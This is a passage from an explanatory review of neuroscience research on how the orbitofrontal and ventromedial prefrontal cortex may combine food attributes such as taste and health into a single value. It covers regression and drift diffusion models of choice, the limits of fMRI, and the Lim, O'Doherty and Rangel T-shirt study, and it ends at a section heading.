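# Attribute-based value integration in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex

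## Attributes, weights and the brain regions in question

Attribute-based value integration is a hypothesis about how the brain assigns value to options. Under this hypothesis, a person judges each feature of an option separately, weights it by how much it matters, and adds the results into one value that she can compare with the values of other options. Neuroscientists have tested the idea mainly with snack foods, and mainly in two neighboring regions at the front of the brain, the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

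Suppose a person can choose between a chocolate bar, which she finds delicious but knows is unhealthy, and a plain cracker, which she rates as neutral on both taste and healthiness. Taste and healthiness are *attributes*, features of an option that matter to the person choosing. The *weight* of an attribute is how strongly it influences her choice. Weights are specific to a person and a context, so the same woman may give health more weight after a visit to her doctor. The *integrated value* of the chocolate bar is its overall value to her, combining its taste and healthiness. Papers also call this subjective value, stimulus value or goal value.

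The weighted additive model is the simplest proposal for how the combining works:

V = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ...

Here V is the integrated value, each a is the level of one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. Suppose she rates foods on each attribute from −2 to +2, and gives the chocolate +2 for taste and −2 for health. The cracker gets 0 for both, so its value is 0 whatever the weights are. If her weight on taste is 1 and her weight on health is 0.4, the chocolate is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and she takes it. If her weight on health rises to 1.5, the chocolate is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and she takes the cracker, even though her ratings of both foods are the same as before.

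Adding the attributes together requires a strong assumption, that no attribute changes what another is worth. For example, one more point of taste must add the same amount of value to a healthy food as to an unhealthy one. Many ordinary cases seem not to fit this assumption (salt improves a soup but ruins a coffee), so experiments are needed to test whether the brain adds attributes this way.

Rangel and Clithero (2014), in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, apply the same sum to an apple, whose attributes range from taste, calories and vitamins to abstract ones such as health and self-image. A weighted sum explains how people can easily judge foods they have never eaten, since attributes such as sweetness and calories are already familiar. This is harder to explain with a popular alternative, in which the brain learns each food's value from repeated experience, stores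 it, and looks it up when needed, though stored values probably do exist for familiar things. The weighted-sum model also implies that an attribute affects a choice only if the brain takes it into account at that moment, however much the person cares about it in general. Under this model, two people may value granola differently because they put different weights on health or because they disagree about whether granola is healthy.

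The idea predates the brain research. In economics it goes back to Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, first published in 1966, which treats goods as bundles of characteristics and assumes that consumers have preferences over the characteristics rather than the goods. In an example from LibreTexts' *Lancasters (1966) Characteristics Model*, a shopper who buys a half gallon of orange juice wants the vitamin C, the potassium and the sweet, tart taste. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, linked this view to the multi-attribute models that behavioral researchers had developed to describe how consumers judge products. Lancaster's theory does not itself require that the values of the attributes simply add up. Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, gives the conditions under which they do. Roughly, the way a person trades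 one attribute against another must not depend on the levels of the other attributes.

The question also interests people who study brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that works on the same principles as a brain. Such a system might have a learned critic that assigns each thought a single number, its valence, marking it as good or bad. If the critic computed valence by adding up terms that people could interpret, they might be able to learn what the agent wants by examining each term.

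### Where the regions are, and what authors call them

The OFC is the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eye sockets. The vmPFC is the lower middle part of the same lobe, and in many human studies it overlaps with medial OFC, the part of the OFC nearest the midline. A third region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), lies on the upper, outer side. Researchers link it to working memory and control, and in research on value integration it comes up mostly in experiments on resisting tempting food.

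Those descriptions are loose, and technical definitions differ. Anatomists divide the cortex into numbered areas by its cell structure. On the orbital surface, area 14 is nearest the midline, areas 11 and 13 are in the center (11 in front, 13 behind), and area 12 is on the outer side. Rangel and Clithero define vmPFC, their value region, as areas 11 and 14 plus part of area 10, and explicitly exclude areas 12 and 13. *Stability or Plasticity?*, a review of medial prefrontal function, instead includes the medial side of area 11 and areas 12, 14 and 25. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* places area 13 at the center of the value region, grouping it with area 11 as the *medial* OFC, and uses vmPFC to mean the inner wall of the lobe, where the hemispheres face each other.

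Different papers can label the same finding with different region names. A 2007 brain-imaging study of bids for snacks reported a value signal in medial OFC, and Rangel and Clithero cite it as a finding about vmPFC. Researchers also disagree about which areas belong to the OFC as a whole, and many studies do not specify which part they examined, as Barreiros, Ishii and colleagues (2021) point out in *Defining an Orbitofrontal Compass*.

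Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, read the human imaging literature as showing that OFC signals are tied to the particular features or identity of a food, while vmPFC signals track a more general value. If that is right, a result labeled "OFC" may support or undercut the additive model depending on which area the study called OFC.

Comparing species adds a second difficulty. Most single-neuron recordings come from monkeys, and according to Barreiros and colleagues, such work in primates typically targets area 13. Most human evidence comes from brain scans, where the value signal usually appears closer to the midline, in vmPFC. The areas researchers study most in each species may therefore not be homologous, that is, inherited from the same region in a common ancestor.

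Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017), in *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, tried to close the gap by scanning four macaques. They studied a strip of cortex that others had called medial OFC, but they called it vmPFC to make comparison with humans easier. Activity there followed the subjective value of the choices, but it fell as the chosen option got better relative to the rejected one, whereas the human vmPFC signal rises. They also noted that nobody had yet reported single-neuron recordings from so far forward in the macaque vmPFC.

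*Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex* reported that neurons in monkeys tracked the higher of two values, whereas human scans had shown activity that tracked the difference between them. It left open whether this discrepancy came from the species or the technique. Papageorgiou and colleagues used the human technique on monkeys and still found a mismatch, so the technique cannot be the whole explanation, though it may well be part of it.

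### What the measurements can show

An electrode next to a neuron records its electrical spikes with millisecond precision. Regression then estimates how the neuron's firing rate changes from trial to trial with each attribute of the options. A neuron that carries integrated value should respond to all the attributes that drive the choice, in the same direction and in proportion to their weights. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* distinguishes such neurons from those that follow one attribute, follow a random mixture, or correctly weigh only some of the attributes. Only single-neuron recording can tell these cases apart cell by cell. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) recorded 322 OFC neurons from two monkeys choosing between drinks.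 At any given time, about 10% of the neurons responded jointly to both attributes of the chosen drink, while 20–30% responded to just one.

A few hundred neurons are a tiny sample of the region. The two monkeys were also experts who had each made tens of thousands of choices, and someone picking an unfamiliar snack may make the decision differently.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can image the whole human brain, but it measures blood oxygen rather than spikes. The signal trails neural activity by about 2 seconds, peaks at 5 to 6 seconds and returns to baseline at around 10 (Guest and Love, 2017, *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*). In the standard analysis, a person rates or bids on each food, and the researcher looks for voxels (the small blocks into which the scanner divides the brain) whose signal rises and falls with the ratings or bids. When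 a paper reports that vmPFC "encodes value", this correlation is often the main evidence.

However, a brain region's activity can correlate with value even if the region doesn't compute it. Rangel and Clithero cite an experiment in which the activity of neck and jaw muscles correlated with the value of the options, presumably because better rewards are more exciting. One way to separate value from arousal is to include foods that people dislike. A value signal should rise steadily from the most disgusting item to the most delicious, whereas arousal is high at both ends and low in the middle.

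A harder problem for the additive model is that the scanner gives only one number for all the neurons in a voxel. Guest and Love estimate that a voxel contains roughly a million neurons. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* gives a much lower figure of 16,000 to 24,000 for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimeters, which would come to about 430,000 in a cube 3 millimeters on a side. With either estimate, different patterns of neural activity could produce the same signal, just as 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both make 8 in Guest and Love's example.

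Apply that to the chocolate bar. Let half the neurons in a voxel respond only to taste, each changing its firing by w1·a1, and let the other half respond only to health, each changing by w2·a2. The average change across the voxel is

½(w1·a1 + w2·a2) = ½V.

The voxel's signal tracks integrated value perfectly, even though no neuron in it combines taste and health. A stricter test, comparing the voxel's sensitivity to taste and health with the weights in the person's choices, would not reveal this either, because in this example they match exactly. So fMRI can show that a patch of cortex contains what an integrated value would require, but not that any single neuron adds the attributes together.

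The blood signal measured by fMRI is also ambiguous. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reviews experiments that combined electrodes and scanning in the visual system of monkeys. The signal reflected the input to a region and the processing within it more than the spikes it sent out, and it could stay at full strength where spiking had stopped. It may also not distinguish excitation from inhibition. If separate taste and health signals both arrive in vmPFC, the scan could therefore show their sum before any neuron there has combined them. A scan and an electrode can also produce different results for the same tissue without either being wrong.

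The third method, decoding, uses the pattern of activity across many voxels rather than the level in each one. The researcher trains a classifier or a regression on some trials and tests whether it can predict an attribute, such as how healthy the food is, from brain activity on other trials. If taste neurons are slightly more common in some voxels and health neurons in others, the pattern can reveal both attributes even where the average reveals only their sum. Olman (2023), in *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data*, argues that regression and pattern analysis can give different but equally valid views of one dataset because several signals share each location. On that view, decoding can find taste in the same region where regression finds value, and both findings can be correct.

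Decoding depends on that unevenness. Guest and Love explain that if every voxel holds the same mixture, the differences average away and the decoder finds nothing, although the information is there. They cite work in macaques in which features were harder to decode from scans when the neurons representing them were poorly clustered. A failure to decode health from vmPFC is therefore weak evidence that health is absent. Successful decoding also needs careful interpretation. Tasty foods are usually valued foods, so a decoder trained on taste may be detecting value. Even a clean result shows only that the information is present, not that the brain uses it to choose.

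### Measuring what an option is worth

All of this requires a numerical behavioral measure of value. The easy way to get one is to ask people to rate how much they would like to eat each food. Ratings are quick, but careless answers have no consequences. Many experiments therefore measure *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give for an item, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964.

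The participant, usually hungry, gets a few dollars and states a bid for each snack. Afterward the experimenter picks one trial and draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the snack and pays the price, which may be well below the bid. Otherwise she keeps her money.

The bid decides whether she buys and has no effect on what she pays, and this is why honesty is her best policy. Suppose the chocolate is worth $2 to her. If she bids $3 and the price comes up as $2.50, she has to pay $2.50 for something worth $2. If she bids $1 and the price comes up as $1.50, she misses a chocolate bar that she would have been glad to get at that price. At any price below $1 or above $3, all three bids lead to the same result as each other. Exaggerating can therefore only cost her money, and so can holding back. In symbols, if the item is worth v, she bids b,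 and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to some maximum M, her expected gain is

(v·b − b²/2) / M,

which is largest when b = v. The equal likelihood keeps the formula short, but the argument works for any distribution of prices that she cannot influence.

The method relies on people understanding the rules, and many first assume they are in an ordinary auction, where bidding low makes sense. A plain bid also cannot go below zero, so a person bids zero both for a food she mildly dislikes and for one that revolts her. Ratings distinguish between disliked foods better. Neither bids nor ratings measure how much of the chocolate bar's $2 came from its taste and how much its unhealthiness took away.

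## Estimating attribute weights from choices

Researchers separate the contributions of taste and health by collecting many decisions about many foods and estimating the weights that best explain those decisions.

Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary self-control is related to the speed with which attributes of healthfulness*, followed the usual procedure. They picked taste and health as candidate attributes. After fasting for four hours, 28 students rated 160 foods from −2 to +2 on taste, health and overall liking, in separate blocks. They then made 280 choices between pairs of foods, knowing they would get the food they had picked on one randomly drawn trial.

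Researchers estimate the weights by using attribute ratings to explain choices, so they collect the ratings and choices separately. Someone who rates the chocolate's taste just after choosing it may raise the rating to match the choice, which makes taste seem to matter more than it did. Rating the foods beforehand may also affect the results by reminding people to think about health. Sullivan and colleagues had the students read a passage on healthy eating before choosing because they wanted to see more self-control, so their weights describe people who had just read that health matters.

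### Fitting the weights

For bids, the standard tool is linear regression:

bid = b + w_taste·taste + w_health·health + error

The fit chooses b and the weights to minimize the sum of squared errors. Each weight is in dollars per rating point, and b is the predicted bid for a food rated 0 on both attributes. Suppose a woman's fit gives b = $1.30, w_taste = $0.60 and w_health = $0.25 (all invented). Her predicted bid for the chocolate bar, rated +2 for taste and −2 for health, is then 1.30 + 1.20 − 0.50 = $2.00.

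De Berker, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Value from Quality and Quantity in Human Decision-Making*, used this method with gift cards. Forty-seven people bid on cards for 13 shops, with 12 different amounts of money for each shop. The researchers fitted a line relating each person's bids to the amounts for each shop, and the slope showed what one more pound there was worth to that person. They then checked whether the slopes predicted which of two £20 cards the person would pick. This check is useful because a weight that shows up only in bids might come from how people bid. But the researchers also used it to decide whom to scan, preferring people whose bids and choices agreed, so the method was already known to work in the scanned group.

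Researchers can test whether attributes simply add by including their product in the model of choices. With gift cards, an extra pound is worth more on a card for a shop the person likes, so quality and quantity multiply. De Berker and colleagues therefore modelled choices using the product of the two as well as each attribute separately. A food researcher can similarly add a taste × health term, and a reliably nonzero coefficient on it would be evidence against a plain weighted sum.

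Yes/no choices need a different formula, because the outcome is a probability. Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w_taste·taste + w_health·health))

The table applies it to five foods. All the numbers are invented. The weights are 1 for taste and 0.4 for health, and b is −0.5, a slight general reluctance to eat. In the last column, the health weight rises to 1.5 and everything else stays the same.

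| Food | Taste | Health | Weighted sum | P(yes) | P(yes) if health weight is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | +1 | +2 | 1.8 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Chocolate bar | +2 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Potato chips | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Plain cracker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rice cake | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Fitting reverses this calculation by estimating the weights from the choices. Suppose the woman accepts the apple, the chocolate and the chips and refuses the other two. With a health weight of 0.4, the probability of those five answers is 0.79 × 0.67 × 0.52 × 0.62 × 0.75, or about 0.13. With a health weight of 1.5, it is about 0.015. The lower weight makes her answers almost nine times as likely, so it fits better. A computer searches for the set of weights that makes the observed answers most likely.

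Five answers are far too few to estimate the weights. She accepted every food with a positive taste rating and refused the rest, so a larger taste weight always fits slightly better and the fitting procedure never reaches a final estimate. Real experiments use a hundred choices or more. In *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success*, people made 100 decisions about whether to eat a food, and the average weights were 1.47 for taste and 1.46 for health. The uncertainty was still large, with 95% intervals of 1.04 to 1.93 for taste and 0.95 to 2.00 for health.

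When people choose between two foods, researchers put the differences between the foods into the same formula. That is convenient, but it hides something. If T and H are the taste and health ratings of foods 1 and 2, then

w_taste·(T1 − T2) + w_health·(H1 − H2) = V1 − V2.

The left side describes comparing taste with taste and health with health, while the right side describes working out one value for each food and then comparing those values. The two sides are equal, so we cannot tell from a good fit to choices which the brain does.

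A *drift diffusion model* also uses the time each choice takes. It treats a decision as evidence that builds up in small steps:

E(t) = E(t−1) + w_taste·taste + w_health·health + noise

For a choice between two foods, taste and health again stand for the differences between the foods on each attribute. Evidence, E, starts near zero, and the person chooses one food when E reaches an upper threshold, B, or the other when it reaches −B. The *drift* is the average change in E per unit of time. A bigger difference in value makes the drift steeper, so choices are faster and, because noise affects them less, more consistent.

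In the simplest version of the model, with no bias at the start and a constant drift v, the probability of ending at the upper threshold is

1 / (1 + e^(−2Bv/σ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise per unit of time. This is the logistic formula again, with each weight multiplied by 2B/σ². So a cautious person, who waits for more evidence, will get larger logistic weights than a hasty one, even if the two care equally about taste and health. The ratio between the two weights is safer to compare across people than their size. Response times help because caution makes choices slower as well as more consistent, which lets the model estimate the threshold separately.

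The last step is to test the weights on choices that the fit did not use. In *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020) fitted each person's odd-numbered choices and predicted the even-numbered ones. The average squared error was 0.170 for a standard drift diffusion model. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, so the weights are informative but leave a lot unexplained. They also asked 37 people to come back after two weeks and choose between new, randomly drawn pairs. The old parameters predicted 77% of the new choices, while parameters fitted to the new choices predicted 78%. Leaving every choice involving certain foods out of the fit would be a harder test, because a person may like or dislike chocolate for reasons that have little to do with how much she values taste in general.

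### How weights mislead

Weights can predict choices well and still misdescribe what a person cares about. Correlated attributes are the most familiar cause. Suppose that in some set of foods, every health rating is exactly the negative of the taste rating. Then

w_taste·taste + w_health·health = (w_taste − w_health)·taste,

and the choices reveal only the difference between the weights. Weights of 1 and 0.4 predict the same choices as weights of 0.6 and 0, so a woman who cares about health looks just like one who ignores it.

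Attributes are rarely perfectly correlated, but weaker correlations also make the estimated weights less precise. In a linear regression with two attributes, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). This barely matters when r is 0.2, where the factor is 1.04, but the variance increases more than fivefold when r is 0.9. The errors in the two weights tend to have opposite signs if the correlation is positive and the same sign if it is negative.

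Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing the items carefully. Sullivan and colleagues tested foods in advance and kept a set whose taste and health correlated at only about 0.2, and de Berker and colleagues randomized the amounts on their gift cards. However, this makes the options somewhat artificial. Many people intuitively believe that unhealthy food is tastier, according to *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices*, and for them taste and health may conflict in a supermarket in a way that they do not in the laboratory.

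A low correlation between two attributes also helps show that one isn't just a stand-in for the other. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* looked at choices between everyday activities, such as going to the park or doing the laundry. How much people enjoyed an activity and how much they felt they should do it were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.04), and both were related to their choices.

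Noise in an attribute's ratings pulls its estimated weight toward zero. In a linear regression with uncorrelated attributes, the estimated weight is roughly the true weight times the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variance that is not noise. If half the variance in a woman's health ratings is noise, a true health weight of 0.4 will come out at about 0.2. Careless ratings can therefore make her seem to care less about health than she does. When health and taste ratings are correlated, the taste weight can also pick up some of health's influence. Having people rate each food twice would give an estimate of the noise.

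The size of a weight also depends on the rating scale. Doubling every taste rating, so that the scale runs from −4 to +4, halves the taste weight and leaves every prediction the same. Someone who uses only the middle of the scale will get larger weights than someone with identical preferences who uses all of it. Researchers often standardize ratings, dividing them by how much they vary, as Maier and colleagues did. This puts taste and health in comparable units, but it makes the weights depend on the foods in the experiment. Adding some very unhealthy foods to the menu raises the standardized health weight even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

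An attribute that nobody measured is harder to deal with, because its influence loads onto the attributes that somebody did. Suppose the woman prefers familiar foods, with a weight of 0.6 on familiarity, and that each extra point of taste goes with half a point of familiarity. If the researcher never asks about familiarity, a linear regression will give a taste weight of

1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3

when the true weight is 1. Testing on held-out choices will not expose the mistake, because taste stands in for familiarity just as well in the new choices as in the old ones.

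Nobody knows which attributes the brain uses. Researchers often use taste and health because people can rate them easily and because the two often conflict, which suits experiments on self-control. But "taste" could be a summary of sweetness, fat, texture and memory, and "health" might be several separate beliefs. Researchers can compare how well different sets of attributes predict behavior, as Suzuki and colleagues did with sets of nutrients, but this only identifies the best of the sets they tested.

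### When an attribute arrives late

So far we have assumed that taste and health start to influence a decision at the same time. If they do not, regression estimates of their weights can be badly wrong, even with perfect ratings.

The chocolate bar scores 3 points higher than the rice cake on taste and 3 points lower on health. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman cares more about health, so each second of thought shifts the evidence by 0.5 per point of taste and 0.7 per point of health. She chooses the chocolate if the evidence reaches +1 and the rice cake if it reaches −1. Taste moves the evidence toward the chocolate at 1.5 per second, and health moves it toward the rice cake at 2.1 per second. If both start together and there is no noise, the evidence moves toward the rice cake at 0.6 per second, and she chooses it after about 1.7 seconds.

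If health starts 0.7 seconds late, taste alone brings the evidence to +1 in 0.67 seconds, and she chooses the chocolate before health has any effect. A researcher who fits a logistic regression to many such choices will wrongly conclude that she puts more weight on taste. A delay of 0.4 seconds distorts the estimate less, since health can still determine the choice. But the evidence has already reached 0.6 by then, and a little noise will often bring it to +1.

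Sullivan and colleagues designed their experiment to look for such delays. In 240 of the 280 choices, each student moved a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two foods in the top corners. The foods appeared only once the mouse was moving, so the path could show a decision as it formed. The researchers cut each path into 101 slices of equal duration. For each slice, they regressed the angle of movement on the taste difference and the health difference. They then looked for the earliest point at which each attribute's effect became significant and stayed so until the end.

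On average, taste began to affect mouse movements about 195 milliseconds before health. For 32% of the students, health never had a lasting effect. The delay was shorter in students with better self-control, which Sullivan and colleagues defined as picking the healthier food when the other one was tastier. Students did this 25% of the time on average, ranging from 2% to 78%. Taste and health took effect at roughly the same time in those with better self-control, in slices 60 and 67, but in slices 56 and 85 in the others.

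Differences in timing accounted for 39% of the variation in self-control between students, or 29% after leaving out those for whom health never took effect. These figures may overstate the role of timing, because a strongly weighted attribute stands out from the noise sooner and so reaches significance earlier even if both attributes started together. Sullivan and colleagues tried to correct for this by tracking when each attribute reached a given fraction of its own final effect and projecting back to its start. With that measure, the share fell to 13% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

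The longer health lagged behind taste, the smaller its weight relative to taste in an ordinary logistic regression, and the lag accounted for about half of the variation in relative weights. When Sullivan and colleagues added the weights to the analysis, timing no longer independently predicted self-control. This would be expected if a late start lowers an attribute's measured weight, but also if the measure of timing is partly a measure of weight.

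Zhang, Willemsen and Lakens raised this sort of objection in *Can Mouse-tracking Reveal Attribute Processing Speeds in Dietary Self-control?* (2018). Taste, health and mouse angles are all related to a person's final choice. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that this shared link with choice accounted for most of the correlation between attributes and angles. They also showed in simulations that a mechanism with no difference in processing speed could produce the same patterns. Sullivan and colleagues replied in *A response to Zhang et al. (2018)* (2019) that the critics' main analysis removes a timing difference even from simulated data built to contain one. If both sides are right, neither method is reliable, and mouse paths alone can't settle whether taste and health are processed at different speeds.

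Maier and colleagues took another route, which needs only choices and response times. They added one parameter to the drift diffusion model, the *relative start time*, which is the start time for health minus the start time for taste. If taste starts first, then

E(t) = E(t−1) + (w_taste·taste + s(t)·w_health·health)·dt + noise,

where dt is the length of a step (8 milliseconds) and s(t) is 0 until health comes in and 1 from then on. If health starts first, the switch goes on taste instead.

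Weight and start time can be told apart because they affect fast and slow choices differently. An attribute that enters the decision late has no influence on the fastest choices and a normal influence on slow ones, while an attribute with a low weight has a small influence on both. Maier and colleagues simulated choices with known parameters and refit the model, which recovered the parameters well enough to distinguish an early start from a heavy weight. The new model also predicted held-out choices slightly better than the standard one, with a squared error of 0.163 against 0.170.

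They fitted the model to data from 272 people in four experiments, including the mouse study. In the 18 students with both estimates, the model's estimates of when health began to affect choices correlated at about 0.5 with the mouse estimates. But health started later than taste in only 130 of the 272 people (48%), and the average difference between the start times was about one millisecond. This conflicts with the idea that health affects choices later because it is more abstract.

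The mix of people probably explains part of this result. Of the 272 participants, 174 were trying to live healthily and had signed a statement committing themselves to a health goal during the choices, and health tended to influence their decisions earlier than it did in the other participants. Sullivan and Huettel (2021), in *Healthful choices depend on the latency and rate of information accumulation*, used a similar model with 79 young adults without dietary restrictions and found the usual order, with taste entering the decision after 409 milliseconds on average and health after 866. The weight on taste was also more than three times the weight on health.

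Other data do not show this gap. *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* planned in advance to use a model like Sullivan and Huettel's, but the analysis gave "little to no support" for separate start times. Each food in that experiment appeared with a nutritional score, which may be quicker to use than a judgment about whether granola is healthy. This could explain why health did not begin to influence choices later than taste, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

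Attempts to change weight and timing provide better evidence that the two are separate. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which instructions told people to consider health, and found that the weight on health rose and its start time moved earlier. Some people changed only one of the two. The clearest separation came from transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak electrical current through the scalp. Maier and colleagues applied it over the left dlPFC of the 174 people with the health goal, dividing them between two directions of current and a sham treatment. Under the direction thought to inhibit the region, people chose the healthier food less often, by about 6 percentage points. Their weight on taste rose, with moderate statistical support, while their start times did not change significantly. The other direction of current had no detectable effect.

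Mood may affect when people start to consider an attribute. In *Negative affect influences the computations underlying food choice in bulimia nervosa*, 25 women with bulimia and 21 without it chose foods after being put into a bad or neutral mood. In a start-time model like Maier and colleagues', the bad mood made the women with bulimia start considering healthiness later.

These results suggest that a person may take the cookie because she considers her health too late in the decision, even if she values it highly, and not only because she values it too little or lacks willpower. Sullivan and Huettel found that slower choices were more often healthy, and that this link was stronger for people who took longer to start weighing health information. They suggest that a waiting period before ordering could help such people, but would do little for someone who gives health almost no weight. This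 is a reasonable prediction from the model, but the experiment never made anyone wait, and people may have taken longer on some choices because they were already inclined to resist the unhealthy food.

Maier and colleagues suggest that people may use timing deliberately. A dieter could briefly consider only health and reject the least healthy foods before considering taste, which might be easier than persuading herself that she dislikes ice cream. In the group with the health goal, a larger gap between start times was associated with more healthy choices. It is still unknown whether people can control the gap deliberately.

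An ordinary regression weight reflects both how much an attribute matters and how long it had to influence the choice, which makes it harder to identify value signals in the brain. Suppose taste affects both a vmPFC signal and a person's choices twice as strongly as health does. The region could be adding up the attributes, weighted by their importance to her, or health could have reached both the region and the decision late.

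## Testing whether a brain signal combines attributes into one value

A brain signal that rises and falls with a person's bids might follow integrated value, or it might follow a single attribute that happens to drive most of the bids. To tell the two apart, researchers model the signal in the same way as they model choices:

signal = c + β_taste·taste + β_health·health + noise

The signal can be the firing rate of a neuron or the response of a voxel. Each β is the signal's sensitivity to one attribute, c is its baseline, and the weights w still come from the person's choices. Researchers can use these quantities to run three tests, each stronger than the last.

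The *response test* checks whether the signal responds to every attribute that influences the choices, and in the right direction. The *ratio test* checks whether it does so in the right proportions:

β_taste / β_health = w_taste / w_health

The signal's sensitivities to the attributes can be compared with the attributes' weights in choice only as ratios, because the sensitivities are in spikes per second or units of blood oxygen and the weights are in dollars or log odds. Weights differ between people, so the signal should differ too. If someone's choices don't depend on how healthy a food is, as was true of some of the dieters Hare and colleagues scanned in 2009, a value signal in that person's brain shouldn't depend on it either.

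In the *indifference test*, researchers find two options that have different attributes but are equally good to the chooser, and check that the signal is the same for both. If the signal is a weighted sum of the attributes, passing the ratio test means it will pass this one too. But the indifference test can also catch a neuron that passes the ratio test even though its responses aren't linear. Such a neuron might level off at high taste ratings, or fire extra spikes for anything sweet, while the line that best fits its responses still has weights in the right proportions.

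For the woman whose weights are 1 for taste and 0.4 for health, the chocolate bar (+2 for taste, −2 for health) is worth 1.2. A yogurt that she rates +1 for taste and +0.5 for health is also worth 1.2. The table shows how three invented neurons would respond to the two foods, in spikes per second above or below baseline.

| Neuron | Spikes per point of taste | Spikes per point of health | Chocolate | Yogurt | Tests passed |
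|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | +10 | +5 | None |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | +7.5 | Response |
| C | 5 | 2 | +6 | +6 | Response, ratio, indifference |

Only neuron C carries her integrated value. For a voxel, however, even the indifference test is inconclusive, because a suitable mixture of taste-only and health-only neurons would produce C's responses on average. A signal also passes the test when researchers find no difference between its responses to the two foods, and a very noisy recording will show no difference between any foods. Researchers therefore need to show that the same signal changes when value changes.

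### T-shirts with Korean words

In *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC Reflect the Integration of Attribute Value*, Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2013) wanted attributes that they could measure separately and switch on or off. They used gray T-shirts printed with Korean words instead of foods, and recruited 36 people who knew no Korean. Each shirt's two attributes were the look of the word (its color and font) and its meaning, which could be unpleasant ("betrayal") or pleasant ("joy").

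On the first day, participants rated how much they liked the look of each word, which they could not yet read. They separately rated how much they liked the meaning of its English translation, which always appeared in the same plain type. Neither rating could influence the other, and on average the two were uncorrelated (r = 0.01). Over the next two days, participants learned the meanings of 30 words from a multiple-choice quiz. They saw another 30 words just as often but did not learn their meanings, because the quiz never showed the correct answers. On the fourth day, they rated in a scanner how much they would like to own each of the 60 shirts, knowing they would receive one.

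Lim and colleagues regressed each person's ratings of the shirts on that person's earlier ratings of looks and meanings. The weights averaged 0.17 for looks and 0.66 for meaning, but the true gap is probably smaller, because the ratings of looks were noisier and noise pulls a weight toward zero. The interaction between looks and meaning averaged 0.06, which Lim and colleagues report as not significant. This is only modest support for simple addition, because the interaction had a standard deviation of 0.17 across the 36 people, which puts the average about two standard errors above zero. Better support comes from comparing words people could read with words they couldn't. Looks had a similar weight in both sets, as the additive model predicts, since learning a meaning should add a new term without changing the old one.

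In the scans, vmPFC activity rose with the shirt's rating for both sets of words. The activity followed both the look and the meaning of words people could read, and only the look of words they could not. The vmPFC signal therefore passes the response test, and the unreadable words provide a good control. But Lim and colleagues did not report a ratio test, which would have checked whether the signal was about four times as sensitive to meaning as to looks. The correlation with overall ratings does not replace this test, because meaning determined most of each rating, so a signal that followed only meaning would also have correlated with the ratings quite well.

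Lim and colleagues also looked for where the brain values each attribute before combining them, and predicted that the regions that process an attribute would also value it. They examined the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that processes visual form, and the posterior superior temporal gyrus, which processes the meaning of words. Activity in the right fusiform gyrus rose with people's liking for the look of a word but not with their liking for its meaning, and the difference was significant. The left superior temporal gyrus showed the opposite pattern, but the difference between the two attributes was not significant, so the evidence that it responds only to meaning is weaker. In both regions, activity rose steadily from disliked to liked words, whereas an attention signal should have been strongest for the most disliked and most liked words.

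The fusiform result for shirts with unreadable words does not fit well. People could judge these shirts only by their looks, yet the fusiform signal did not reach the usual threshold. Lim and colleagues suggest that people paid less attention to these shirts, which is possible but was not part of the prediction.

They then asked whether these regions communicate with vmPFC. They looked for regions whose activity over time was coupled to vmPFC activity while people viewed each type of shirt. The model included the ratings, so two regions could not appear coupled merely because both followed what people liked. The superior temporal gyrus was coupled to vmPFC only when people could read the words, while the fusiform gyrus was coupled to it in both conditions. One would expect this pattern if the two regions send attribute values to vmPFC, which adds them up.

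Coupling doesn't show the direction of influence, though, so the result would look the same if vmPFC were sending signals to the other two regions, or if another region were driving all three. Lim and colleagues argue against the simplest kind of feedback. If vmPFC sent an overall value signal to both regions, the fusiform gyrus should respond to meaning as well as looks, but its response to meaning was close to zero. They concede that they cannot exclude a more selective kind, in which vmPFC contains separate "looks" and "meaning" neurons that each signal back to the matching region. In that case, no neuron in vmPFC would need to combine the two attributes.

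An earlier study by Basten and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found a similar arrangement for gains and losses. Amygdala activity tracked potential losses, ventral striatum activity tracked potential gains, and vmPFC activity tracked the net value. It is less clear that this study involved two attributes, because a gain and a loss may be different levels of one attribute, money.

### What single neurons combine

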